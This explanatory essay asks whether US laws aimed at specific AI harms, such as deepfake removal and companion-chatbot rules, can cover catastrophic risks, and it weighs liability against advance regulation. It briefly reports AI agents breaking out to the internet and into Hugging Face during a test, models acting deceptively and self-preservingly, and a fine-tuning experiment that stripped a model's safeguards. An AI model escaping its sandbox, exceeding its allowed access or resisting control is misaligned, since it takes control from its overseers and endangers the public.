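# Can Laws Aimed at Specific AI Harms Cover Catastrophic Risks That Have No Victims Yet?

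## How harm-specific AI laws work, and which risks they leave open

The United States regulates AI through many separate statutes, most of them passed by states. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and almost 150 became law (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). Much of this legislation addresses injuries that people have already suffered. Nearly every state now bans nonconsensual sexual deepfakes (realistic AI-made sexual images of a real person), and over half have rules on deceptive AI-made campaign material. These are harm-specific laws, each of which addresses one kind of injury and defines a wrongful act and usually a victim.

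A much smaller group, the frontier laws, puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models because of what those models might do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from late 2025, are the most prominent state examples. These laws address catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or very large damage. Several American statutes and bills set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No AI system has yet caused an event of that size, so legislators have no survivors or bereaved parents to hear from. Those who worry about catastrophic risk can try to extend the harm-specific laws they already know how to write, or they can write a different kind of law.

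### Five parts of a statute

A harm-specific statute has five parts: an actor, a forbidden act, a mental state (the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove), a victim and a remedy. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law that President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, has all five. Its full title begins "Tools to Address Known Exploitation", and the harm it covers was already known when the law was passed.

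Much of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) concerns the person who posts the picture. The Act makes it a crime to use an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable individual, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery". A digital forgery is one that someone has made or altered with AI or other technical means and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real image. If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the adult did not consent to its publication, that the adult had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that its content is not a matter of public concern. The Congressional Research Service, in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), counts seven offences in the Act, four for publishing and three for threatening to publish.

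The offence requires a human being to have knowingly published the image. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show either that the defendant intended to cause harm or that the publication caused it, and the harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. For images of minors, prosecutors don't need to show harm, but they must show that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

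The victim must be an "identifiable individual", which Congress defined as someone who appears in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, is visible. The remedies are a fine or prison (up to two years for publishing an image of an adult, three for a minor), forfeiture of the material and the proceeds, and mandatory restitution.

The rest of the Act concerns websites and apps. Since May 19, 2026, a "covered platform", roughly a public site or app that mainly hosts what its users post, has had to have a process for handling removal requests. Once the person in the image, or a representative, sends a signed notice, the platform has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. Under these provisions, a company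 breaks the law by failing to act. The notice serves roughly the same purpose as the mental-state element in the criminal provisions, since a platform that has received one can hardly claim it didn't know about the image.

The Act does not give victims a right to sue, although Curl and Rozenshtein describe it as creating one. A separate 2022 federal statute lets people sue those who disclose their intimate images, but the Congressional Research Service says it is unsettled whether that statute covers deepfakes. The Service also notes that the Act's criminal provisions distinguish "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", while its removal provisions mention only the depictions, so a court could conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes. But the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the better reading is probably that platforms must remove deepfakes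 too.

James Strahler, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Act and received a 15-year sentence on September 8, 2026, as Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that sentence presumably rests on his other crimes, since a forgery offence carries three years at most and he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The case began when a woman told local police that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Other women came forward later, and police turned to the FBI. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, Strahler had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. The Act places no duty on anyone for supplying such tools, and it forbids publishing a forgery or threatening to publish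 one, but not making one.

Removal also depends on the victim noticing the image. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a law firm's guide from November, concedes that people have difficulty finding out whether a deepfake of them exists. Services match images by "hash", a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the picture even slightly, and Thakker (2026), in *Regulating Deepfake Porn Impacts the Sex Work Industry*, argues that victims will therefore have to file a separate request for every variant. Victims also have to act themselves if the platform ignores them. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a consumer notice from September, directs them to a government site where they can report a missed deadline.

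### The same parts in a chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over many conversations. It applies to the "operator", meaning whoever makes such a platform available to users in California. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For a user whom the operator "knows is a minor", it must also disclose that the user is talking to an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

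The word "knows" is SB 243's only mental-state element, and it limits the law a good deal, because an operator that never learns a user's age owes that user none of the special duties toward minors. The victim is anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation, meaning actual harm to the person who sues. That person can sue for a court order, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. By contrast, Congress left enforcement of the deepfake law to prosecutors and the FTC.

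An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have required operators to submit to regular independent third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted text has no such requirement, but audits returned within a year in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents have sued its developer, OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about methods he used. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) that his mother brought a photograph of him to the signing event.

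Adam's Law replaces SB 243's rules for known minors with broader ones, as National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. Operators that admit children must document a risk assessment before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. They must also undergo independent child-safety audits, the first such requirement in the country, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

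As of December 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act is fully in force. Its criminal provisions took effect the day it was signed, and its removal duty took effect in May 2026. SB 243 has no general start date, so it took effect on January 1, 2026, under California's default rule, except for annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which begin on July 1, 2027. Under the same default rule, Adam's Law would start on January 1, 2027, at the earliest. If so, the older duties toward known minors still apply.

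Congress had used a similar model when there were almost no AI laws. FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 statute whose name combines the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act with the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act, was written for one group, the victims of sex trafficking. It created criminal and civil liability for platforms that facilitate, promote or support prostitution, which narrowed Section 230, the federal provision that shields websites from much liability for what their users post. Several websites reacted by banning sex workers altogether. Thakker describes workers who reported lost income and more dangerous working conditions afterwards. Thakker also expects platforms to over-remove lawful material under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, though this is a forecast about a removal duty only months old. FOSTA-SESTA is still a fair precedent for both the strength and the weakness of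 harm-specific laws. Such a law can change how a whole industry behaves, but it may harm people outside the group it was written to protect.

### Before the harm, or after

An ex ante rule imposes a duty, such as testing, auditing or reporting, before any harm occurs. Ex post liability is an obligation to pay, or exposure to punishment, that arises only after harm. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is worth more where a harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for anyone to respond. But prevention requires legislators to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, they may well forbid too much. Responding afterwards lets them learn from real cases, though the people hurt in the meantime have to bear their losses and then go to court to recover them. Liability also prevents some harm, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them.

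Harm-specific laws can impose duties before anyone is harmed, as the California statutes do. An operator must have its suicide protocol in place before any particular user is in danger, and Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before release. These laws are narrow because they cover only the harms they list. A company assessing its chatbot for dangers to children under Adam's Law has no reason under that law to check whether the underlying model can explain how to culture a pathogen.

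Victims can be identifiable or statistical. An identifiable victim is a particular, known person who has been harmed, as Adam Raine was, according to his parents. Statistical victims are an unknown number of unidentified people who might be harmed, such as the teenagers whom a badly designed chatbot would hurt next year. (The TAKE IT DOWN Act uses "identifiable individual" more narrowly, for someone who could be recognised in the picture.) A safety duty can protect statistical victims, but they cannot sign a removal request or show injury in fact.

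### Two risks with no victims yet

Uplift is the added ability to do harm that an AI system gives a person, compared with other available tools. The concern is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon who could not have made one alone. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside the limits its developer or user set, without a person directing it to do so.

In May 2025, a background paper for a California legislative hearing, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, cited findings that advanced AI can facilitate the creation of biological and chemical weapons, and evidence of models behaving in deceptive and self-preserving ways. The paper contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision software with frontier risks that were, for the moment, "speculative and remote", though possibly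 catastrophic. "Remote" is now a poor description of loss of control, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, but neither loss of control nor AI-assisted weapons development has yet caused a catastrophe.

The table sets both risks, as they stand before anyone is hurt, beside an ordinary deepfake case.

| Part | Sexual deepfake | Biological uplift, before an attack | Loss of control, before an event |
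|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The person who posts it; the platform that leaves it up | A would-be attacker, if there is one yet; the developer stands a step back | **Missing**: software is not a person in law, and no human gave the order |
| Forbidden act | Publishing without consent | Preparing a weapon, which is already a crime | **Missing** until the system does something |
| Mental state | Knowledge, plus intent to harm or actual harm | Present in the attacker, doubtful in the developer | **Missing** |
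| Victim | The person in the image | **Missing** | **Missing** |
| Remedy | Prison, restitution, removal | Prison, if police find the attacker in time; **no one can claim damages** | **Missing**: no one to punish and no injured person to sue |

When an AI model helps someone develop a biological weapon, there is no victim yet, so no one can sue. Criminal law is more useful, since police can arrest someone who is preparing a weapon before anyone dies. But they have to find that person first, and the arrest doesn't affect the developer, who is best placed to test the model and restrict what it will explain. The developer typically knows only that some stranger might misuse its product, which is far less than the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a person who posts a forgery to know.

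Loss of control would leave more elements of an offence missing than a biological attack would, and some would still be missing after the harm occurred. After a biological attack, there would be an attacker with an intention and identifiable victims, even if nobody could afford to compensate them. If an AI agent shut down a hospital network without anyone's instructions, there would also be victims, but the shutdown would be a crime only if a person had done it knowingly, and a prosecutor might not find such a person. The developer may have been careless, but a statute that makes knowing publication the offence does not cover carelessness. Legislators would have to write a different offence or leave the matter to the general law of negligence.

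Drafters can do without some of the missing parts. The platform provisions of the TAKE IT DOWN Act require no proof of intent, and Adam's Law requires precautions for children whom no one has yet harmed. In principle, a legislature could treat pathogens the same way. Whether narrow laws can reach uplift and loss of control depends partly on drafting and partly on what courts will accept. Even if they can't, there is still the political question of whether passing them makes it easier or harder to pass broader laws that do reach these risks. It could become easier because legislators and agencies gain practice, or harder because the narrow laws use up attention and leave people feeling that AI has been dealt with.

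## The view that laws on uses and actual harms are enough

Some influential people in American AI policy think legislators should not regulate how companies build AI models, even to prevent a catastrophe. They would punish people who use AI to do harm, make those responsible pay for the injuries, and wait for evidence before going further. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compared an AI model to a hammer in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, "but lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made". a16z invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in how AI is regulated, but people outside the industry defend the position too, and its defenders differ on what it involves.

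### Four versions of the view

a16z's fuller programme, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, starts with existing criminal, civil-rights and consumer-protection law. The Justice Department and other agencies would look for gaps in that law, and any new statute would deal only with "marginal risk", the risk that AI adds to what people can already do without it. But a16z accepts some rules that apply before harm occurs. It would require chatbot providers to have protocols for users who express suicidal thoughts, much as California did in SB 243. Developers of base models (the general models on which other products run), except the less powerful ones, would have to disclose a few facts, such as who built the model and what it is for. a16z also suggests, as an option, that a federal office test AI for its usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for "the ability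 to evade human control". a16z doesn't say what should happen if those tests show that a model is dangerous.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more concerned with which government acts. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he complained to a House subcommittee that European-style rules treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of some theoretical future crime. He asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models and leave the safety of those models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. States would still police harmful uses after the fact under their general laws. He wants this partly because state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. That is also a reason for the government to examine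 frontier models before anything goes wrong, which Thierer seems to accept if federal officials do it.

Thierer tolerates only some federal action. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause AI development and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (R Street Institute, 2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked the bill as an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech.

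*Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns*, published in May 2024 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, sorts 28 concerns about AI by the response each deserves. ITIF recommends AI-specific regulation for only four: government surveillance, harmful decisions by AI, fraud and identity theft, and safety risks. For the concern that AI makes bioweapons easier to build, it recommends general regulation, which applies whether or not anyone used AI. For entirely new biological threats and "superintelligent" AI, it recommends no regulation, only policies such as funding research or supporting industry standards.

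Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from a theory about how technology spreads. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but had no will of their own. They restated the thesis that September in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They argue that policy should concentrate on deployment because people can intervene at each of the many steps between a new capability and its effect on society.

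The Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026 does not fit that sentence easily, because it came out of an internal test and not a product that a customer was using. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and they also called for standards of organisational governance. They could fairly say that a company deploys an agent as soon as the agent can reach other people's computers. But then much of what happens inside an AI laboratory counts as use that the law may regulate, whereas the hammer-maker was to be left alone.

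### The arguments

All four versions rely on the difficulty of writing rules for a harm that nobody has seen. A legislature that can't describe the harm has to describe the technology, for example by its computing power or training cost, and such descriptions soon become outdated. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast from January 2026, Perault and two colleagues argue that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete in a field where even the meaning of "AI" keeps changing. Companies can also game a threshold. *What Counts as an AI Startup*, also from a16z, gives the example of a developer that outsources part of its training costs to stay under the limit.

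These are good objections to thresholds based on computing power or cost. They are weaker against frontier law in general, since Perault himself suggests in the same discussion that thresholds could depend on a company's impact and market presence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) offers a related alternative, a frontier statute that regulates large AI developers as companies, as American law regulates finance and insurance firms. It argues that rules aimed at models and rules aimed at uses may both fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier AI.

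Use-based laws have a definition problem too. Congress could define a "digital forgery" because it had plenty of examples. Legislators can define a catastrophic result fairly easily, for instance as more than 50 deaths, but they have much more trouble defining the conduct that would lead to it.

Defenders of the use-based view reply that legislators mostly don't need to write new prohibitions, because general law already forbids the harmful conduct. Murder is illegal whatever the weapon, and in Perault's words "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". He thinks prosecutors need technical training and better coordination between agencies. Thierer quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which announced in 2024 that the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else.

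David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, applied this reasoning to catastrophes in September 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who head the two companies, had said that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Sacks told them to go ahead without asking Washington. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), a sympathetic column in a conservative outlet, reproduces his post. He warned that their companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and he objected to any approval process that would supersede that liability. The size of that exposure is uncertain, and a16z's proposal that judges in negligence cases take account of a defendant's good-faith safeguards would reduce it.

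Much of American law doesn't fit the hammer comparison either. Perault points out that Congress never put regulatory burdens on the basic protocols of the internet and email, and he presents this as the normal history of technology regulation. But Thierer cites aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety as precedents for overriding the states. Federal agencies inspect aircraft designs without waiting for a crash, and they require evidence that a new drug is safe before anyone can sell it. So history supports both approaches, and the disagreement is over whether a frontier model is more like an email protocol or an aircraft. An AI agent, unlike a hammer, can also act on its own.

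A more positive reason to wait is that legislators can learn from real cases what to write. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argues in the firm's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that the United States should focus regulation on marginal risk, and nobody can measure marginal risk without data. Chatbot law is an example. In May 2024, ITIF listed unhealthy personal attachments to AI among the concerns that needed no new policy. By the time California passed SB 243 the following year, families had made specific allegations about what chatbots had said to their children, and legislators could write duties that addressed those allegations.

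This way of learning works much better for a harm that arrives as many separate injuries than for one whose first instance might kill thousands of people. Near misses can fill part of the gap, since the Hugging Face break-in taught people a good deal without killing anyone. But people can learn from a near miss only if they hear about it. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the details of the break-in came from OpenAI itself and from outside investigators it let in, who agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. A policy that waits for evidence depends on whoever controls that evidence, and a purely use-based law does not require developers to share it. The federal testing that a16z suggests might help with this.

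Perault writes that large companies can put dozens of lawyers and engineers onto compliance and start-ups can't, so rules meant to restrain the biggest developers may end up protecting them from competition. Both a16z and Thierer quote Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official: "paperwork favors the powerful". Once a developer releases an open model, which anyone can download and modify, it can't watch how people use the model or take it back. Any duty to prevent misuse is therefore harder for that developer to meet than for a company that runs its model on its own servers. According to a16z, uncertainty about regulation is already discouraging open releases.

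The evidence for this is thin. Perault gives no estimate of what compliance would cost a start-up. Thierer's best example is a Colorado law that the state's governor said would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", and that legislators voted to delay because of its costs and confusing provisions. This is a good reason to be wary of broad AI statutes, but it is weaker evidence against a law confined to a few very large developers, which would leave most start-ups alone. Adjusting the threshold for which developers are covered does less to address the worry about open models, because a large developer can release an open model too.

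Open models are another reason to put defences outside the model. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", since anyone can already download countless open models, many of them developed overseas. Duties on American developers won't change what those models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems". In biology, DNA-synthesis screening is an obvious candidate. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. These checks present the same obstacle whether an attacker learned what to do from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate in virology. Such screening fits ITIF's category of general regulation well. In cybersecurity, a16z wants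 antitrust exceptions so that AI companies can share information about misuse, and fewer obstacles for banks that want to defend themselves with AI.

People who want frontier laws can accept all of this, and many probably would. But mandatory screening is a rule that applies before any harm occurs, and it protects statistical victims, so a legislature that requires it can't also maintain that law has to wait for an injury. Screening also has gaps, since a well-equipped laboratory may be able to make its own DNA, and screening does nothing about loss of control. The nearest equivalent for loss of control is ordinary computer security, which OpenAI's agents got past twice, once to reach the internet and again at Hugging Face.

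### The letter that called the risks hypothetical

Much of the case for waiting depends on catastrophic risk being speculative. In an August 2024 letter to Governor Newsom, eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical". The bill would have required frontier developers to assess whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. Mission Local notes that it was unusual for federal legislators to intervene on a state bill. Newsom vetoed the bill in late September.

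Two years later, after the Hugging Face break-in, the site contacted the signers again. Most declined to comment or didn't respond. Two, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna said "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". He blames the break-in on reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success, and wants an AI Safety Institute that would regulate it.

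Khanna's answer is consistent with opposing a state bill, but it doesn't defend the word "hypothetical", and it isn't the use-based view, because a federal body that regulates a training method would reach further into development than a duty to assess risks. Wiener says of the people who dismissed his warnings as science fiction, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." He has reasons to say so, since he is running for Congress with financial support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. He has a point about loss of control, but the mass-casualty events that SB 1047 was written to prevent have still not happened.

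### What the evidence on biology can show

There has been no biological weapons incident comparable to the Hugging Face incident, so the claim that the risk is speculative has to be tested with indirect evidence. Two findings from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in February 2026 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without. On its face, this result supports the view that the marginal risk from AI is small. The models did not make novices competent at virology, presumably because much of the difficulty lies in manual skill and noticing what has gone wrong.

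Those percentages reflect very few successes. If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly four people finished with AI and five without. With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed an effect even if AI had doubled or halved a novice's true chance of finishing. It can rule out a very large uplift for novices, such as one that let half of them finish, but not a moderate one, which would still matter for a weapon that only one group has to build. The models also dated from mid-2025, and no one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. A few novices completed the sequence without AI, which is an argument for DNA-synthesis screening whether or not chatbots add to the risk.

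Anthropic's statement concerns a newer model and a different kind of user. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, the company said Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

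This is a developer's judgement about its own product, without a measured success rate like the trial's. People who suspect, as Sacks does, that the leading companies want regulation that shuts out competitors will discount it. Still, Anthropic could test the model in ways that outsiders could not, and a company gains little in court by declaring its product dangerous. The statement describes the model with its protections removed, so it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from it. It does show that at least one developer thinks a model it has built can already provide uplift to capable groups.

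The two findings are compatible, since a tool can help a trained team a great deal while offering little help to a beginner. They don't establish how likely an attack is, but they make "speculative" a poor description of the capability. Anthropic learned what Mythos 5 could do by testing it, and safeguards restrict users' access to that ability. A law that applies only to harmful uses requires neither the tests nor the safeguards, so until someone is hurt, both would depend on the company's fear of liability and its good sense.

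## The view that catastrophic risks need rules before any harm occurs

Fear of being sued makes companies careful, and that may be enough for ordinary accidents, but people who want rules before any harm occurs think it fails for catastrophes. Their best argument comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares making people pay for the harm they cause with setting safety requirements in advance. Shavell argued that the choice depends on four factors: whether the public authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

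Shavell thought the law already followed these factors fairly well. It leaves the typical tort (a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone) mainly to the courts and directly regulates many activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Frontier AI could cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot that gives one teenager dangerous advice looks like an ordinary tort, while a model that helps someone start an epidemic looks more like a public health hazard.

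### Who knows, who sues and what it costs

The strongest argument for liability is that firms know more about their own risks than regulators do. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) shows that a regulator that can't see how dangerous each firm is has to set one standard for all of them, and the best it can do is choose the level of care that suits a firm of average risk. Safer firms then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm chooses its own precautions using what it knows about itself. AI developers plainly know more about their models than any agency does, as Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 suggest.

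But developers don't know everything about their models either. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, points out in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that new abilities can appear abruptly. One model went from failing completely at logic and maths questions to answering them almost perfectly, just because its developers trained it for longer. People also observe only the abilities they test for. A company that never checks whether its model understands pathogens has no reason to take precautions, and fear of liability might discourage it from checking, since the results could become evidence against it.

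Governments may know things that developers don't. Shavell extended his model to cover a regulator with information about the risk that firms lacked, and he found that regulation could then correct for firms that underestimated the danger. Thierer's point about classified intelligence fits this case, because an agency may know which groups are trying to build weapons. Developers therefore do have an advantage in knowledge, but it is smaller than it first looks.

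The chance of a lawsuit is harder to judge. Shavell observed that firms often escape suit for environmental and health damage because nobody can trace the harm to its source, or because it is spread across so many people. An AI catastrophe would give many people a strong reason to sue. After a biological attack, however, they might struggle to show which model contributed, since the attacker could have consulted several models and a textbook, or used an open model on a private computer that kept no records. If an AI agent escaped from its developer, investigators could probably reconstruct what happened from the developer's logs, which a court could order the company to produce. This factor therefore supports advance rules more strongly for misuse than for loss of control.

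Liability costs less to administer than regulation. Under the negligence rule, a company is liable only if it took less than reasonable care, and Shavell (2012) noted that this rule is cheap to enforce because courts examine conduct only after harm has occurred. A regulator has to check firms whether or not they ever hurt anyone. That cost is a good reason not to inspect every business that uses a chatbot, but a much weaker reason not to inspect frontier model developers, because there are few of them and the possible losses are so large.

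### Companies that could not pay

The argument for advance rules rests mainly on the remaining factor, ability to pay. A party is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay in full for the harm it might cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a party may take too little care even if it understands the risk perfectly. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000, because either would cost them everything they have. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

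The mathematics is short. Suppose a company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the company to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h,

the cost of the precautions plus the expected harm. If the company has assets y, and victims will sue with probability q, it will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

because it can't lose more than it has.

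Now take an AI developer worth $50 billion whose model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Assume that victims would certainly sue and win, and that a precaution costing $100 million would halve the risk. (These figures are only an illustration, and nobody has measured such a probability.)

| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
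| Expected loss at a 0.1% chance | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Saving from halving the risk | $500 million | $25 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $100 million | $100 million |
| Result of taking it | Gain of $400 million | Loss of $75 million |

The precaution is worth more to society than it costs, but the developer turns it down, even if nobody at the company is reckless or badly informed. If victims had only a 50% chance of bringing a suit, the developer's saving would drop to $12.5 million.

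The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, since a company that takes proper care then owes nothing. If courts treated this precaution as proper care, it would save the developer all $50 million of its expected liability instead of half, but it would still cost twice what it saved.

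A larger company would behave differently. A developer would break even on the precaution if it were worth $200 billion under strict liability, or $100 billion under negligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth far more than either. The argument is therefore strongest for smaller developers, but legislators who want to spare start-ups tend to aim advance rules at the biggest companies.

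Companies' inability to pay for the damage is a good reason for advance rules about the very worst events. But a company worth $50 billion could pay for $1 billion of damage, the usual statutory threshold for a catastrophe. Advance rules for harms nearer that threshold therefore need to be justified mostly on other grounds, such as the difficulty of tracing an attack to a model.

Shavell warned that safety rules still leave companies too willing to engage in a dangerous activity, because a company that obeys the rules doesn't bear all of the expected losses that remain. Suppose a law forces the developer to buy the $100 million precaution. Its remaining expected liability is $25 million, so it will release the model if it expects to earn more than $125 million. But society still faces $500 million in expected harm, so the release is worthwhile for society only if the benefits exceed $600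 million. The benefits of many models might well exceed that amount, because users can gain more from a product than they pay for it, but a rule that required only the precaution wouldn't stop the release of models whose benefits fell short.

Prison could deter some people who have too little money to fear damages, as Shavell noted, though punishment is costly for society. A prison sentence would also require an offence that fits the developer's conduct, and existing harm-specific laws mostly don't provide one. Legislators could instead try to fix liability itself, for example with the asset and insurance requirements that Shavell (2005) examined in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

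### Irreversible harm and the lack of earlier cases

Damages can pay for a victim's medical care or support a family that has lost its income, but they do much less for a society that has lost a large part of its population. Even a company with unlimited money could not undo a pandemic. For harm on that scale, liability is useful almost entirely as a deterrent, and a limit on what a company can lose weakens that deterrent.

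A developer cannot recall an open model once others have downloaded it. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin note that Llama 2, a leading open model when they wrote, is a file of about 140 gigabytes that takes little more than an hour to download on an ordinary connection. A court can make the developer pay for harm afterwards, but any safeguard that depends on withholding the model has to come before release.

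Courts also need cases to learn from. Judges and juries have worked out what reasonable care means for drivers and doctors by deciding a very large number of injury cases, so drivers and doctors can find out roughly what a court expects of them. A frontier developer can't look up how much effort a court would expect it to put into preventing an AI agent's escape. The negligence rule works well in Shavell's model partly because he assumes the law has set the right level of care. A developer that has to guess that level may guess too low, or spend money on the wrong precautions.

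Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in don't help courts much, because a failure that injures nobody rarely leads to a ruling on how much care was enough.

### From advance rules to rules for the technology

Setting rules before any harm occurs does not require a broad law. Mandatory DNA-synthesis screening addresses a single danger, and a legislature could write a similar rule for each catastrophe it foresaw. Scholars who want a broader law doubt that legislators can foresee every catastrophe.

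Kolt borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who studied financial crises and used it for extreme events that people struggle to predict but easily explain afterwards. Kolt argues that the market won't prevent such events, because AI companies are under pressure to outperform each other and the harm falls on society at large rather than on them. Kolt found that the American and European proposals of the time had three gaps. They did too little to address general-purpose systems, on which many other products depend; the spread of AI tools to people who would misuse them; and damage to social and political institutions. The final version of the EU's AI Act has since partly closed the first gap by putting duties on developers of general-purpose models.

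To fill these gaps, Kolt offers five principles for regulators, drawn from public health, finance and climate policy:

- **Anticipation:** regulators should make preventing large-scale harm an explicit aim.
- **Diversification:** they should use several strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.
- **Scalability:** those strategies should work at a much larger scale.
- **Experimentation:** regulators should keep trying new strategies and checking whether they work.
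- **Recalibrating risk:** when regulators weigh costs against benefits, the worst outcomes should count for more.

Kolt presents these proposals as a starting point. A legislature couldn't enact them as they stand because they don't settle which companies a law should cover or what it should make them do. But they do explain why harm-specific laws might not be enough even if each one worked. Legislators who respond to injuries one at a time have no particular reason to look for a large harm that none of those laws covers.

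Arbel and colleagues want the law to regulate AI as a technology, including during research and development, as well as its particular uses. They begin with an experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who asked a Meta language model how to obtain live 1918 influenza virus in order to release it. The model refused. After the researchers spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, it gave step-by-step advice.

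This is weak evidence about biological weapons. Arbel and colleagues concede that the recipe isn't the hardest part, which fits the poor results of the novices in the 2026 laboratory trial. It is better evidence about control, because a small team cheaply undid the precautions in a model that Meta had spent an estimated $5 million training.

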